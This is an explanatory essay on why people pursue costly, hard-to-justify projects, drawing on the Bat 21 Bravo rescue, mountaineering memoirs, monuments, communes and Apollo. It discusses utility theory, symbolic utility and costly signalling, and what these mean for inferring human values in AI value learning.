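# Why people pursue costly projects they cannot easily justify, and what this means for modelling human values in AI

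## Choices that resist justification, and the models they trouble

A costly project is one that seems to require more money, effort or risk than any benefit its participants can state would justify. Examples include flights to the Moon, great monuments, climbs of deadly mountains, and rescues that risk many lives to save one. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about why people take on such projects and whether the standard theory of rational choice can account for them. The dispute has recently begun to matter in practice to artificial intelligence researchers, some of whom want AI systems to infer people's values from their behaviour. That inference is unusually hard to make from costly projects.

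### The rescue of Bat 21 Bravo

On 2 April 1972, a North Vietnamese missile destroyed an American EB-66, an electronic-warfare aircraft escorting bombers near the border between North and South Vietnam. Five of the six men aboard died. The sixth, a 53-year-old navigator named Iceal Hambleton, call sign Bat 21 Bravo, parachuted down among some 30,000 enemy troops in the first days of a full invasion of the South. He had a working radio, and an American pilot had watched him land.

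The pilot called for any helicopter in the area. *Mission to Dong Ha* (Whitcomb, 2004) describes what followed. Four Army helicopter crews answered, and two of them flew across a river into gunfire from every side. One of the two helicopters, a transport with a crew of four, made a forced landing. Three of the crew died when it exploded, and North Vietnamese soldiers captured the fourth, a gunner named Jose Astorga. The next day, ground fire drove off two Air Force helicopters, and the defenders shot down one of the light aircraft keeping watch over Hambleton. One of its two crewmen was captured. The other, Mark Clark, hid near the river, so the rescuers now had two men to reach.

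Rescuers tried again on 6 April, after days of bombing. In a magazine account, Whitcomb describes how Captain Fred Boli, who led the force, flew low over the route to draw fire, drew very little, and ordered the rescue to proceed. Captain Peter Chapman had insisted on flying the helicopter, although it was not his turn and he had orders to return to the United States. Gunfire hit the helicopter within 100 metres of Hambleton, and it crashed, killing all six men aboard. A day later a missile brought down another observation plane, and neither crew member returned.

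Commanders in Saigon then forbade further helicopter attempts, and a small ground team took over. Hambleton was a keen golfer, so the controllers circling above steered him towards the river by naming holes on courses he knew, each giving a distance and a direction. Thomas Norris, a Navy SEAL who had already brought Clark out, and Nguyen Van Kiet, a South Vietnamese commando, dressed as fishermen and went upriver in a sampan to get him. Two other commandos had balked the night before at following one American to save another. When Norris and Kiet brought Hambleton back, he had been on the ground for eleven and a half days. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, in *Rescue of Bat 21*, calls it the largest rescue operation in the service's history.

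Published death tolls differ less than they appear to. Whitcomb's figures add up to eleven rescuers dead and two captured, and Whitcomb's book *The Rescue of Bat 21* gives the same eleven deaths. Busboom (1990), in *Bat 21*, a case study for the US Army War College, gives no fewer than 17. But Busboom includes the five men who died in Hambleton's own aircraft, before any rescue began, and assumes that all four men on the first helicopter died, when Astorga survived as a prisoner. Without those six, Busboom's total is also eleven.

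Busboom also counts more than 800 strike sorties in direct support of the rescue, as many as 90 in a day, and eight aircraft destroyed (other counts give five). The Air Force imposed a 27-kilometre no-fire zone to protect Hambleton, in the middle of a battle that its South Vietnamese allies were losing. The ranking American adviser to the affected division wrote that "a worse decision could not have been made". Busboom is less sure that the zone made much difference, since the weather was bad and parts of the division were already retreating in disorder.

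The official case for the rescue was that pilots were valuable, that the promise of rescue kept up morale, and that prisoners of war were a political liability for Washington. Hambleton also knew secrets from years of work with strategic missiles, and he accepted that this may have influenced the effort. It can hardly have motivated the first helicopter crews, who knew little about the downed aircraft when they set out. Mike Rosebeary, who flew the gunship that crossed the river with them and barely got it back, told Whitcomb that helping anyone in trouble was "just a natural thing", with "no questions asked". Norris told a reporter that of course he would do it again. Hambleton guessed that taxpayers would "probably shoot me" if they knew the cost.

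The commanders were more guarded. After the loss of 6 April, Colonel Cecil Muirhead, who directed the rescue forces, told his superiors that "all reasonable actions had been accomplished". He and the commander of the helicopter squadron later argued that slow rescue aircraft should go in only against much weaker defences. Busboom notes that no rule at the time set how many lives could be lost in a rescue before someone had to call it off. General John Vogt, commander of the Seventh Air Force, faced a similar choice two months later, when he sent a huge force deep into North Vietnam to rescue a single airman, and nobody died. He recalled weighing perhaps a dozen aircraft and crews against one man, and going ahead because the certainty of rescue was "the one thing that keeps our boys motivated".

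Morale is a real benefit, and the wider record supports Vogt. One history that Whitcomb cites credits Air Force rescue units with 3,883 recoveries during the war, against a reported 71 rescuers lost, or about one for every 55 people recovered. Rescue as a standing practice therefore saved far more lives than were lost in carrying it out. That average does less to explain why men went back for Hambleton after two days in which they had learned about the guns there. Aircrew take heart from believing that their comrades will come whatever the odds, so the morale benefit depends on rescuers not stopping to ask whether a particular rescue is worth it.

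Other costly projects have nothing to do with war. The United States spent years and a fortune putting twelve astronauts on the Moon, then sent nobody back for half a century. Medieval towns began cathedrals that no one then alive would see finished. Climbers pay to attempt peaks where they know others have died, and passers-by jump into rivers and onto railway tracks to save strangers. People who do these things can usually say why, but the benefit they name sounds too small to justify what they spent or risked. Whether it really is too small is disputed.

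### Utility, preference and value

Judging that a project demanded too much requires some way to compare what a person gave up with what they gained. Economists usually use a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number. For example, a climber might prefer reaching the summit to turning back, and turning back to dying. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, and so do 100, 99 and 0. The numbers need not measure money or pleasure, and the climber need not calculate anything, but the preferences must be consistent. Someone who prefers the summit to a retreat, a retreat to staying at home, and staying at home to the summit has circular preferences, which no set of numbers can represent.

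Once risk comes in, the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(act) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Here each x is an outcome, u(x) its utility and p its probability. The theory holds that a rational agent picks the act with the highest total. Suppose that going on must end either at the summit or in death. A climber who assigns a utility of 3 to the summit, 2 to turning back and 1 to death should go on whenever the chance of survival is better than one half. A climber who assigns 100, 99 and 0 should go on only if it is better than 99 in 100. Both rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the first should accept a much higher risk of death.

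The same arithmetic applies to the flight of 6 April. A crude version counts only how many men survive and assumes that a man left on the ground will die. The helicopter carried six men and went in to rescue two. If p is the chance of bringing both out and q is the chance of losing the helicopter with everyone aboard, flying changes the expected number of survivors by 2p − 6q. The flight is worth making when p is more than three times q, so a leader who put the risk of losing the helicopter at 10% would need a better than 30% chance of rescuing both men. Boli had drawn almost no fire on his own passes over the route. He may have had an ordinary reason to go, and the crash does not show that he chose badly given what he knew.

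Nobody can observe Boli's utilities directly, so economists tend to infer preferences from choices. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to someone based on what they choose. In this sense, a person who could have stayed at base but flew instead preferred to fly. The method is attractive because it doesn't rely on what people say about themselves, and in these cases they often say little. But utility in this sense is only a record of choice, and the word has an older meaning.

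Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two meanings of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a decision. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility. People can report experienced utility in the moment or from memory, but the two reports differ because memory distorts past episodes in systematic ways. These distortions can even lead people to prefer an option that is worse in every respect.

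Once the two meanings are separated, one can ask whether people choose what will feel best. Kahneman and Thaler (2006), in *Anomalies*, treat this as a testable version of the utility-maximisation hypothesis and find it false. To choose what will feel best, people must be able to forecast, at least without bias, how things will feel, and the research they review shows that people often cannot. Kahneman and Thaler sort the errors into four kinds. People decide in one emotional or bodily state and experience the result in another, as when a climber signs up for an expedition while warm and rested. Deciding draws their attention to features they will hardly notice later. They rely on faulty judgements of past experiences. They also misjudge how far they will adapt to new circumstances, a mistake that Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, also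 blame for bad forecasts.

This is a serious problem for anyone who explains costly projects by the satisfaction they bring. It is less clear how much it counts against the people who undertake them. The test uses good feeling as the standard, and choices fall short of it. But Chapman's decision to fly does not seem to have been a forecast of how he would feel afterwards, and if he was not making a forecast, he cannot have made a wrong one.

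He may instead have been acting on a final value, something a person wants for its own sake. Most reasons depend on further reasons. An airman wants altitude to avoid gunfire, and wants to avoid gunfire to live. The chain has to stop somewhere, and at that point the person can offer no further justification. So a climber or a rescuer who runs out of reasons is not necessarily confused. But someone who had made a mistake, or who had a motive they would rather not admit, might stop giving reasons at the same point.

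### Why the choices matter to value learning

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from what they do or what they have written. Designers are drawn to this approach because any list of values they wrote themselves would leave things out. One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that would best explain an agent's observed behaviour. All such inference needs a decision model, which is an assumption about how people turn their beliefs and values into choices, including the mistakes they make. In ordinary life, a rough model is often enough. If a man takes an umbrella on a wet morning, it is fairly safe to conclude that he wants to stay dry.

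If the same system were given the record of Hambleton's rescue, it would have to treat the rescuers' choices as values, mistakes or noise. If they express values, then to serve these men well it would help them mount the next attempt, or at least not stand in the way. If they are mistakes, it would do better to talk the men out of it, or to send the aircraft where they would save more people. If they are noise, meaning random departures from what people normally want, it would average them away and learn nothing from them. The flight logs fit all three interpretations. A system that chose the wrong one could do real harm while working as designed, either by losing lives for something nobody wanted or by quietly removing something people would have died for.

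### Five explanations and where they part

There are five competing explanations for why people pursue costly projects. The most conservative is that people do maximise utility, but get it from loyalty and achievement as well as from comfort and money. The signalling explanation is that people choose these projects because they are costly, which proves a strength or devotion that an easier act could not. A third explanation is that people make mistakes, as when a vivid victim or a bad forecast leads them to a choice they would not defend on reflection. The commitment view holds that some reasons for acting do not depend on whether the act benefits the agent, as when a crew flies because it has promised to. Finally, people may value the pursuit itself and take up the goal for the sake of the struggle to reach it.

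These explanations differ on whether a utility function can represent what such choices express. In one sense it can, because the definition doesn't limit what counts as an outcome. A modeller can include "we did not leave him there" in the description of an outcome and assign it a large number. The worry is that any behaviour can be accommodated this way, in which case the method explains none of it. Kahneman and Thaler made the hypothesis that people maximise utility testable by tying utility to feeling. A deeper objection is that a promise or a duty may not work by making one outcome better than another, and that representing it as a number changes what it is.

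The other dispute is over whether behaviour can show which explanation is right. Chapman's flight fits all five. He may have prized loyalty, wanted his squadron to see his courage, misjudged the guns, felt bound by an unspoken promise, or loved the work. The head count above could not separate a man who gave extra weight to rescue from one who merely thought the odds were good, because both would have taken off. To tell such motives apart, an observer would have to know what Chapman would have done with nobody watching, or with a more accurate estimate of the risk, but the record of 6 April contains only the one flight.

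## The view that people maximise utility, but from more sources than comfort and money

The simplest way to fit costly projects into the standard theory is to include more than comfort and money in the utility function. A climber who wants mastery as well as comfort may maximise utility by spending a freezing night on a ledge. The theory allows this because it requires only that preferences be consistent. Likewise, a parent who gives up a night's sleep for a sick child can still be maximising utility.

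According to the University of Cassino's *Extra-economic motivations*, the economist Tibor Scitovsky divided satisfactions into comfort and stimulation. Comfort frees life from pain and bother. Stimulation is rewarding in itself, but it takes more effort at the start because people need training and skill to appreciate it. Climbing offers almost no comfort but a great deal of stimulation. The psychiatrist George Ainslie goes further and holds that every choice comes from an internal marketplace where rewards of all kinds compete on a common scale. If he is right, people trade loyalty, pride and a warm bed against one another at some rate, and they pursue a costly project when an unusual reward outweighs the usual ones.

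### The evidence from mountaineering

Mountaineering is a hard case for this approach because so little of it is pleasant. The behavioural economist George Loewenstein presented it as a challenge to utility theory in *Because It Is There* (1999). The title is George Mallory's famous but uninformative explanation of why people climb Everest. According to *What Mountaineering Can Tell Us About Human Motivations* (Cole, 2013), a summary for market researchers, Loewenstein turned to climbers' books because climbers are not very forthcoming when asked directly.

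The books describe "unrelenting misery": extreme cold, exhaustion, hunger, altitude sickness, the risk of frostbite and snow-blindness, and a very high death rate. Sports Illustrated's *Cold Courage* (1989) gives a similar first-hand account of a 1988 expedition to climb a new route up Everest's 12,000-foot east face without bottled oxygen or Sherpas to carry supplies. The writer admits he questioned his own sanity more than once. The Himalayan Club's *The Unaccommodated* quotes Aron Ralston, who set out to climb all 54 of Colorado's 14,000-foot peaks alone in winter, on the "suffering, cold, nausea, exhaustion, hunger" he felt. He said that neither these nor the joy and euphoria meant anything, because they were all part of the experience.

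Philosophy Now's *What's the Value of Mountaineering* doubts that the pleasure of a short time on the summit makes up for the long slog of most ascents. It therefore finds it misleading to compare climbers with cocaine users, who also accept a risk for the sake of enjoyment, because the drug works at once and without effort. The climber John Thackray rates the good moments more highly in *The Psychological Utility of Mountaineering*, describing a pleasure "sometimes verging on ecstasy". He explains it with a Freudian theory that climbers seek out danger to relive a child's relief at beating a fear, and have to keep going back because the old fear never quite leaves them. His case rests mostly on the opinions of psychoanalysts and on his own experience.

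Companionship does not make pleasure a better explanation either. According to Cole, Loewenstein found plenty of comradeship in the older books but loneliness and alienation in the recent ones, and concluded that modern climbers are more honest. Fashions in memoir may also have changed. Memory is a more plausible explanation, because people judge a past episode largely by its best or worst moment and its ending. A climber who reaches the top may therefore remember a terrible month fondly. But some of the climbers wrote that they had noticed their memory of an expedition change almost as soon as they reached an objective, and they carried on climbing anyway.

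Climbers' published memoirs are an odd sample, because the people who write them survived, kept going back, and know that readers enjoy an ordeal. The books are still good evidence that some people climb repeatedly while expecting to be miserable, which is enough to show that they want something other than comfort.

### Loewenstein's four motives

Loewenstein describes four motives that economists had neglected. One is self-signalling, in which people act partly to prove to themselves what kind of person they are. People cannot observe their own courage directly, so they infer it from what they do, as they would a stranger's. Joining a gym can make someone feel like a healthy person, but the feeling fades if they never go. Climbing a mountain is better evidence because, as Cole notes, it is practically impossible to fake. Loewenstein treats this motive separately from the wish for fame, which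 climbers tend to disguise by giving an expedition a scientific or humanitarian purpose. If they miss the summit, they can still claim to have achieved that purpose.

People also want to finish what they have started, even when finishing brings them nothing else. Loewenstein suspects that this urge is hard-wired, and that people use goals to stick to a plan when they would rather have something pleasant now. This helps a climber leave a warm sleeping bag, but higher up it can turn into summit fever, when climbers continue past their agreed turnaround time although they know it could kill them.

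In APS Observer's *Mountainous Memoirs*, Loewenstein recalls a 1986 holiday in the Canadian Rockies on which bad weather had ruined one climb after another. On one of the last days, the other climbers in the hut below Mount Assiniboine saw the weather and went down. Loewenstein, frustrated at having climbed nothing decent, insisted that he and his wife go up. They climbed the ridge in a white-out and got into trouble on the descent, and he says he almost killed her.

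Mastery is the satisfaction of being good at something difficult and of controlling one's surroundings. Exercising a skill absorbs attention and pushes other worries aside, and feeling in control makes pain easier to tolerate and reduces fear. Cole suggests this may be why climbers seem calm about dangers they think they can influence but are afraid of falling rocks.

Meaning is the hardest of the four to pin down. The evidence for it comes from climbers who have nearly died, almost all of whom say they want to spend more time with the people close to them and less on careers and possessions. Loewenstein suggests that a reminder of death stops people putting off what matters to them. That is a reason to value a narrow escape afterwards, but less clearly a reason to seek one, since someone who took that reminder seriously might well stop climbing.

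### Nozick's symbolic utility

A climb may also matter because of what it represents. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the philosopher Robert Nozick uses the term "symbolic utility" for the worth an act has because of what it stands for, apart from what it causes. In one of his examples, people may keep supporting a drug law after learning that it does little to reduce drug use, because the law stands for their opposition to drugs. Similarly, flying back for Hambleton stood for never abandoning a comrade, whatever the chance of getting him out.

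*Nozick's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that Nozick thought utility theory insufficient to account for the variety of human action. His remedy was to add to it. A rational person, he proposed, chooses the act with the highest decision value:

DV(A) = a × CEU(A) + b × EEU(A) + c × SU(A)

CEU is the causal expected utility of act A, EEU its evidential expected utility, and SU its symbolic utility. The weights a, b and c show how much each counts for the person deciding.

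The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the older dispute behind the first two terms, which is about which probabilities belong in an expected utility. Causal decision theorists weigh an outcome by how likely the act is to bring it about, while evidential decision theorists weigh it by how likely it is given that the person performs the act. For instance, choosing a dangerous route doesn't make a climber brave, but it is evidence that she already was. If she wants to be brave, that evidence raises the evidential expected utility of choosing the route but not the causal one. The second term therefore already includes self-signalling.

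Suppose this climber must choose between the usual route up a peak, with bottled oxygen, and a new route without it. The new route is more dangerous and less likely to get her to the top, so it has a lower causal expected utility. But it is better evidence of her courage, and to her it symbolises climbing the mountain without help. She gives the three terms weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Route | Causal | Evidential | Symbolic | Decision value |
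|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 5.5 |
| New route | 5 | 8 | 6 | 2.5 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.9 |

She takes the new route. Without the symbolic term, the usual route would have scored higher, by 5.2 to 4.1. The usual route also scores higher, by 6.2 to 5.8, if she moves 0.1 of weight from the symbolic term to the causal one.

Unlike the other two terms, the symbolic term does not include probabilities. An outcome with no chance of happening adds nothing to an expected utility, because its value is multiplied by zero. But an act can symbolise something it has no chance of bringing about. According to Wikipedia's account of the book, Nozick held that people may achieve symbolically even what is causally or conceptually impossible. The utility belongs to the act itself, so a rescue that will probably fail can express loyalty as fully as one that will probably succeed.

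A half chance of a symbolic act also does not have half the act's value. A commander who cannot decide whether to send a helicopter for a stranded man might toss a coin. If going is worth 10 to him and staying is worth 0, the expected utility of the toss is 5. But the man's friends might see the toss itself as a sign of indifference to whether he lives, and the commander might think it worse than an honest decision to stay. The toss would then be worth less than 0, which no weighted average of 0 and 10 can give.

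Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Ramsey, and symbolic utility*, connects this with the work of Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 first showed how to measure a person's utilities from their choices among gambles. Ramsey's method needs events that the person doesn't care about in themselves, such as how an ordinary coin lands. He called propositions about such events ethically neutral. The commander's toss is not neutral, because he minds having tossed at all. Cooper argues that symbolic utility is part of the apparatus used to construct expected utility and can't be reduced to expected utility. If so, an economist would have to know which acts have meaning for someone before using that person's gambles to measure anything.

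Nozick therefore changes the theory more than Loewenstein does. A modeller can add mastery or a finished goal to the outcomes and still calculate expected utility in the same way. If the modeller adds symbolic utility, people still maximise something, but it is no longer an expected utility.

### Risk as part of the value

So far, danger has appeared only as a drawback that other goods might outweigh. In *A Plea for Risk* (2013), Ebert and Robertson, both philosophers who climb, argue that danger can be part of what makes mountaineering worth doing. They begin with how dangerous climbing is. Denali, in Alaska, has roughly 6.3 deaths per million hours of climbing, compared with about 0.5 for cycling and between 3.4 and 8.5 for motorcycling. Climbing indoors is much safer than climbing Denali, and some kinds of mountaineering are probably more dangerous. The ice climber Will Gadd has counted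 27 friends dead in the mountains. But two people who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about whether the risk is justified, and Ebert and Robertson are interested in that disagreement.

The usual defence of climbing is that goods such as contact with nature, challenge and exhilaration justify it despite the risk. One defender, Kevin Krein, treats risk as only a means to these goods, and points out that there are easier ways to get a thrill, such as driving fast. Ebert and Robertson reply that those thrills are different. The exhilaration of climbing, they argue, comes from getting up an exposed face on which a mistake could kill, and would not be the same without the danger. Their example is Louis Lachenal, who could no longer climb seriously after frostbite on the first ascent of Annapurna. He took to driving dangerously but, by his friend Lionel Terray's account, did not find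 what he was looking for.

They conclude from this that risk is part of the goods of climbing and not merely a means to them. If climbing is valuable partly because of the experiences it brings, and the risk makes those experiences what they are, then climbing is valuable partly because of its risk. They restrict the claim to risks that climbers take and overcome competently. The climber must have good evidence that the danger is within her abilities and then climb with enough skill, so surviving a reckless climb by luck doesn't count.

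The argument is persuasive about where the value comes from but less persuasive about how much there is, since an experience can be unlike any other and still not be worth dying for. The argument also fits rescues badly. The crews who went after Hambleton would have preferred to find no guns along the river, so if their flights were justified, they were justified despite the risk.

The utility model can accommodate this result, though awkwardly. In the simple calculation, reaching the summit has a fixed value and danger only lowers the chance of enjoying it. If Ebert and Robertson are right, danger also changes what the summit is worth, so the modeller has to assign a utility to "reaching the top of a dangerous face by skill" instead of to "reaching the top". A climber who tolerates risk for the sake of other goods should accept any improvement in safety that doesn't reduce those goods, whereas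 one who values overcoming risk should at some point refuse, as the 1988 Everest party did with bottled oxygen. However, that refusal fits self-signalling and mastery equally well.

### Whether the added motives predict anything

A list of motives is not much use if it can only name a motive for each climb afterwards. Of Loewenstein's four motives, goal completion is the most useful for making predictions. Suppose that each metre climbed is worth 2 to a climber below her goal, because falling short feels like a loss, and 1 beyond it. If the effort and danger of each metre count as 1.5 against it, she will climb exactly to her goal and stop, wherever she has set it. Someone who simply liked height or views would have no reason to stop exactly at her goal.

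Mountaineers care about arbitrary height thresholds. The fourteen peaks above 8,000 metres have a prestige that slightly lower mountains lack. A commenter in an Econlib (2014) discussion of Everest guesses that Americans would have set the threshold at 25,000 feet, between the heights of Jannu and Annapurna III, which would have included several more mountains. This example doesn't distinguish the wish to complete a list from the wish to impress people who know it.

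A laboratory task comes closer to doing so. Psychologists asked adults and children aged four to six to choose between two goals. When participants saw both goals and what each required before choosing, they chose the one that required less. When they learned only after choosing that their goal required more, they stuck with it unless the experimenters explicitly devalued it. A motive that begins once someone adopts a goal explains this difference, whereas a fixed taste for one of the goals does not.

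The mountain equivalent is the turnaround time, the hour at which climbers agree in advance to head down, wherever they are. In the Alliance for Decision Education's *Everest and Extreme Decision-Making*, Ken Kamler, an expedition doctor who was on Everest during the 1996 disaster, discusses these times as protection against bad decisions in the moment. If goals have a pull of their own, climbers should break their turnaround times more often the nearer they are to the top, even when the weather and their remaining strength are the same. Nobody seems to have published counts that would show whether they do.

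The four motives are less informative when taken together. A climber just below the summit at two in the afternoon may want to finish and to prove her nerve, but she may also think that a master of the craft knows when to turn back, and she may care more about her family than the peak. Walton College's *Why Do Consumers Risk Their Lives to Climb Mountains* describes research in which climbers took satisfaction chiefly from preparing well, managing danger skilfully and living up to their values, and less from reaching the top. Such climbers could turn back and still feel that they had succeeded. Three climbers in the 1988 party went for the summit. Stephen Venables reached it, and the other two turned back not far below. The four motives can explain all three decisions, but they could have explained the outcome just as well if all three had gone on.

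Symbolic utility has this problem in a worse form. Going on might stand for courage, but Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, also argued that adopting a principle makes one act stand for all the others that fall under it. Breaking a turnaround time once would then stand for always breaking it, which is a symbolic reason to go down. The formula does not fix the value of either meaning or the weight c, and a change of 0.1 was enough to reverse the choice in the example above. Thackray's Freudian theory has the same problem, because it is used to explain both bold and timid behaviour. When Reinhold Messner set up a base camp in the Himalaya and then went home without explanation, Thackray took it as a sign of great self-awareness.

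Defenders of the enlarged model can reply that ordinary economics works in the same way. A restaurant owner who knows that people get hungry can't predict what a particular diner will order, but can predict roughly what will happen if prices go up. The added motives should likewise be judged by how well they predict shifts in behaviour when conditions change, such as the position of the goal, the order in which people learn the costs, or how much control they have over the danger. Climbers do respond to costs in the way the model requires. Loewenstein told the APS Observer that he had been an avid climber "until I had kids and couldn't tolerate the risk". The model can explain this change by the fact that he had more to lose, even if he still liked reaching summits as much as before.

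This is a good answer to the charge that the motives merely rename the behaviour, at least where a motive has a mechanism that can be tested outside mountaineering. Goal completion and mastery have such a mechanism, but symbolic utility so far does not, which leaves it more exposed to the complaint that a utility function can fit any behaviour. The laboratory result that supports goal completion also raises a difficulty, because the same people prefer the cheaper or the more expensive goal depending on when they learn the price. A modeller can accommodate this by counting an abandoned goal as a loss in its own right, but the same pattern would appear if people were simply slow to admit that they had chosen badly.

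## Costly projects as signals of power and loyalty

A climber who takes a dangerous route partly to find out whether she is brave is signalling to herself. Signals to other people work similarly. People cannot see each other's strength, wealth or loyalty directly, and anyone can claim to have them, so a claim alone proves little. An act that takes a lot of effort, risk or money proves more if people without the quality would find it too demanding. On this view, a project that looks wasteful benefits its participants through what onlookers conclude about them, though the participants may not mention this.

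### How a costly signal works

Suppose one ruler is strong and another is weak, and their rivals cannot tell which is which. A ruler the rivals believe is strong gets a payoff of 10, because they leave him alone. A ruler they believe is weak gets 2. Either can build a great tomb. Building it lowers the strong ruler's payoff by only 4, since he has labour to spare, but lowers the weak ruler's by 12, because he has to take men away from the harvest and the city walls. If rivals treat a tomb as proof of strength, the results are as follows.

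| Ruler | Result if he builds | Result if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 − 4 = 6 | 2 |
| Weak | 10 − 12 = −2 | 2 |

Looking strong is worth 8, which is more than the tomb costs the strong ruler and less than it costs the weak one. Only the strong ruler gains by building, so the rivals are right to take the tomb as a sign of strength. If the tomb cost the strong ruler 2 and the weak one 6, both would build and the rivals would learn nothing about which ruler was strong.

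The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that rich people consume conspicuously to display their wealth. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence applied similar reasoning to jobs. If able people find a degree easier to earn, employers can sensibly pay graduates more even if they learned nothing useful. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a handicap, which proves the bird's quality because it makes survival harder. Zahavi later extended this to all animal signals and called it the Handicap Principle. Other researchers have since used it to explain human generosity, risk-taking, religious ritual and monuments.

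Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Zahavi's version of the principle is wrong and that biologists accepted it through a misunderstanding. Zahavi held that signals are honest because they are wasteful. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to vindicate this. In Grafen's model, however, signals are honest because a given increase in display harms a weak male more than a strong one. Each male displays as much as is worthwhile in his condition, and selection favours efficient signals over wasteful ones.

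If the strong ruler could build the tomb for nothing while the weak one still had to pay 12, it would prove strength just as well, although nobody had wasted anything. The signal can also stay honest when both rulers face the same cost. If building costs each of them 5, but the weak one gains only 3 from looking strong because someone soon exposes him, he still won't build. So the honest signaller's cost is neither necessary for honesty nor enough to produce it. According to Vetmeduni (2023), the veterinary university in Vienna, a later model confirms that trade-offs keep signals honest and that the Handicap Principle can be rejected. Penn and Számadó also worked on that model, so it is not an independent check on their argument.

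This criticism doesn't refute the basic idea of costly signalling, but it changes what counts as evidence for it. Researchers have to show that a project would have cost a weaker or less committed party more, or benefited it less, and not just that the project was enormously expensive. Penn and Számadó complain that biologists have mostly measured the absolute costs of signals and seldom tested Grafen's model. Much of the research on monuments has the same gap.

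### Monuments as displays of power

The archaeologist Bruce Trigger gave the best-known account of monuments as signals in 1990. He based it on two general principles rather than measurements of particular buildings, as Bradley (2001) explains in *The Birth of Architecture*. The first is that people normally use as little effort as they can, so a tomb or temple far larger than its function requires stands out as an exception. The second is conspicuous consumption, with energy in place of money. Control over energy, including other people's labour, is the most basic form of political power, and a huge building shows that its owner can use up a great deal of it.

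Later archaeologists described this in Darwinian terms as "wasteful advertising". An elite that uses labour to build a monument could have used it to raise children, so the monument shows the elite's ability to win political contests. Rivals benefit too, because they can avoid a fight they would lose, and potential followers can see whom to join.

In 1997, Fraser Neiman tested this model on the Maya. Maya rulers put up stone monuments carved with dates, so the latest date at a site shows roughly when its rulers stopped building. Neiman used the latest dates from 69 sites to estimate the broad regional trend in when building ended, which he attributed to an ecological disaster. He then measured how much earlier or later each site stopped than the trend predicted, and how far apart two sites had to be before these differences were no longer related. From this he inferred that members of the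 elite had left failing sites to compete for power at others, on average 65 kilometres away, and that their arrival increased competition there and kept monument building going for longer.

This is more informative than a tally of labour, because it ties building to competition. But Neiman's data are dates, and they don't record anyone moving. Sites near each other might also have stopped building late because they shared better water or soil. The broad trend has also been hard to establish. *Terminal Long Count Dates and the Disintegration of Classic Period Maya Polities* (Ebert, Prufer and colleagues, 2015) used an updated set of 89 final dates to test an older proposal that the Maya abandoned their centres from west to east, and found no such direction. Maya states instead seem to have contracted around seven core areas, and in three regions monument carving died out over 24 to 127 years.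 That does not refute Neiman's account of competition, but we need the correct regional pattern to estimate which sites lasted unusually long.

A more basic difficulty is that many monument builders seem to have had no rulers. Trigger assumed that monuments always come with a social hierarchy. Gillespie (2013), in *Early monumentality in North America*, points to African monuments built by mobile herders who left no sign of inequality, and to North American earthworks that are thousands of years older than intensive farming or stratified society there. The science magazine Nautilus describes a similar case at Kaillachuro, in the Peruvian Andes, where egalitarian hunter-gatherers began building burial mounds about 5,300 years ago and kept adding to them for more than 2,000 years. These groups might still have been signalling, perhaps to show a neighbouring group how many workers they could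 gather. But in that case archaeologists can no longer infer from a monument that someone powerful was in charge, which was the main attraction of Trigger's account.

Signalling also explains the size of monuments better than their form. Bradley notes that farmers in central and western Europe lived in massive longhouses until about 4500 BC. Long after people had stopped living in them, builders in Britain and Ireland raised burial mounds with the size, layout and sometimes the orientation of these longhouses, although such houses had never been built there. Any large enough heap of earth would have shown command over labour. The builders apparently also wanted to recall how their ancestors had lived, and command over labour alone doesn't explain that motive.

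### Sacrifice and loyalty in communes

A costly act can also show loyalty. Members of a commune share work and property, which makes communes attractive to people who want to eat without working. A commune could keep such people out by demanding sacrifices that only a committed member would think worthwhile. If this works, communes that demand more sacrifice should last longer.

The anthropologist Richard Sosis and the psychologist Eric Bressler tested this prediction in 2003 with historical records of 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. They counted the constraints and rituals that each commune imposed, such as giving up alcohol or meat, surrendering possessions, remaining celibate, and limiting contact with outsiders, and compared the counts with how long each commune lasted. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many requirements as secular ones, and the religious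 communes with more requirements lasted longer. Among secular communes, the number of requirements made no difference.

The result for religious communes is what the theory predicts, although strictness may not have caused their longevity. A commune that lasts for decades has more time to add rules and probably leaves fuller records of them. The secular result is harder to explain. Giving up meat or living apart from outsiders is a sacrifice whatever a person believes, so it should have driven away half-hearted socialists as well as half-hearted Christians.

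One possible answer is that sacrifice was a good test of commitment only in religious communes. A believer who expects a reward from God has a reason to accept celibacy that an impostor lacks. In a secular commune, committed members may have found the rules nearly as irritating as uncommitted members did, and if so, the rules would not have separated the two groups. This would fit Penn and Számadó's point that cost alone does not make a signal honest. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge offered an explanation that does not involve signalling. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now and can see whether they are getting it, whereas members of a religious one expect their main reward after death, so a disappointing year is less likely to make them leave.

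Research on living groups shows a similar split. Ruffle and Sosis (2007) ran field experiments on cooperation in Israeli kibbutzim, which are communal settlements. Religious men, who perform most of the collective ritual in Orthodox Judaism, cooperated more than religious women or secular members of either sex. Among these men, cooperation rose with how often they took part in ritual. Ruffle and Sosis leave open whether ritual makes men cooperative or attracts men who already are. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) bases its conclusion on a comparison of 11 secular groups, including four American fraternities that make heavy demands on their members. So the evidence that sacrifice builds loyalty comes mostly from religious groups, and the effect may depend on what those groups believe.

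### The Moon landings

Unlike the builders of the early mounds, the people who decided to go to the Moon left a record of their reasons in memos, speeches and a tape recording. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion at the time, well over $200 billion in today's money. NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget at its peak in the mid-1960s.

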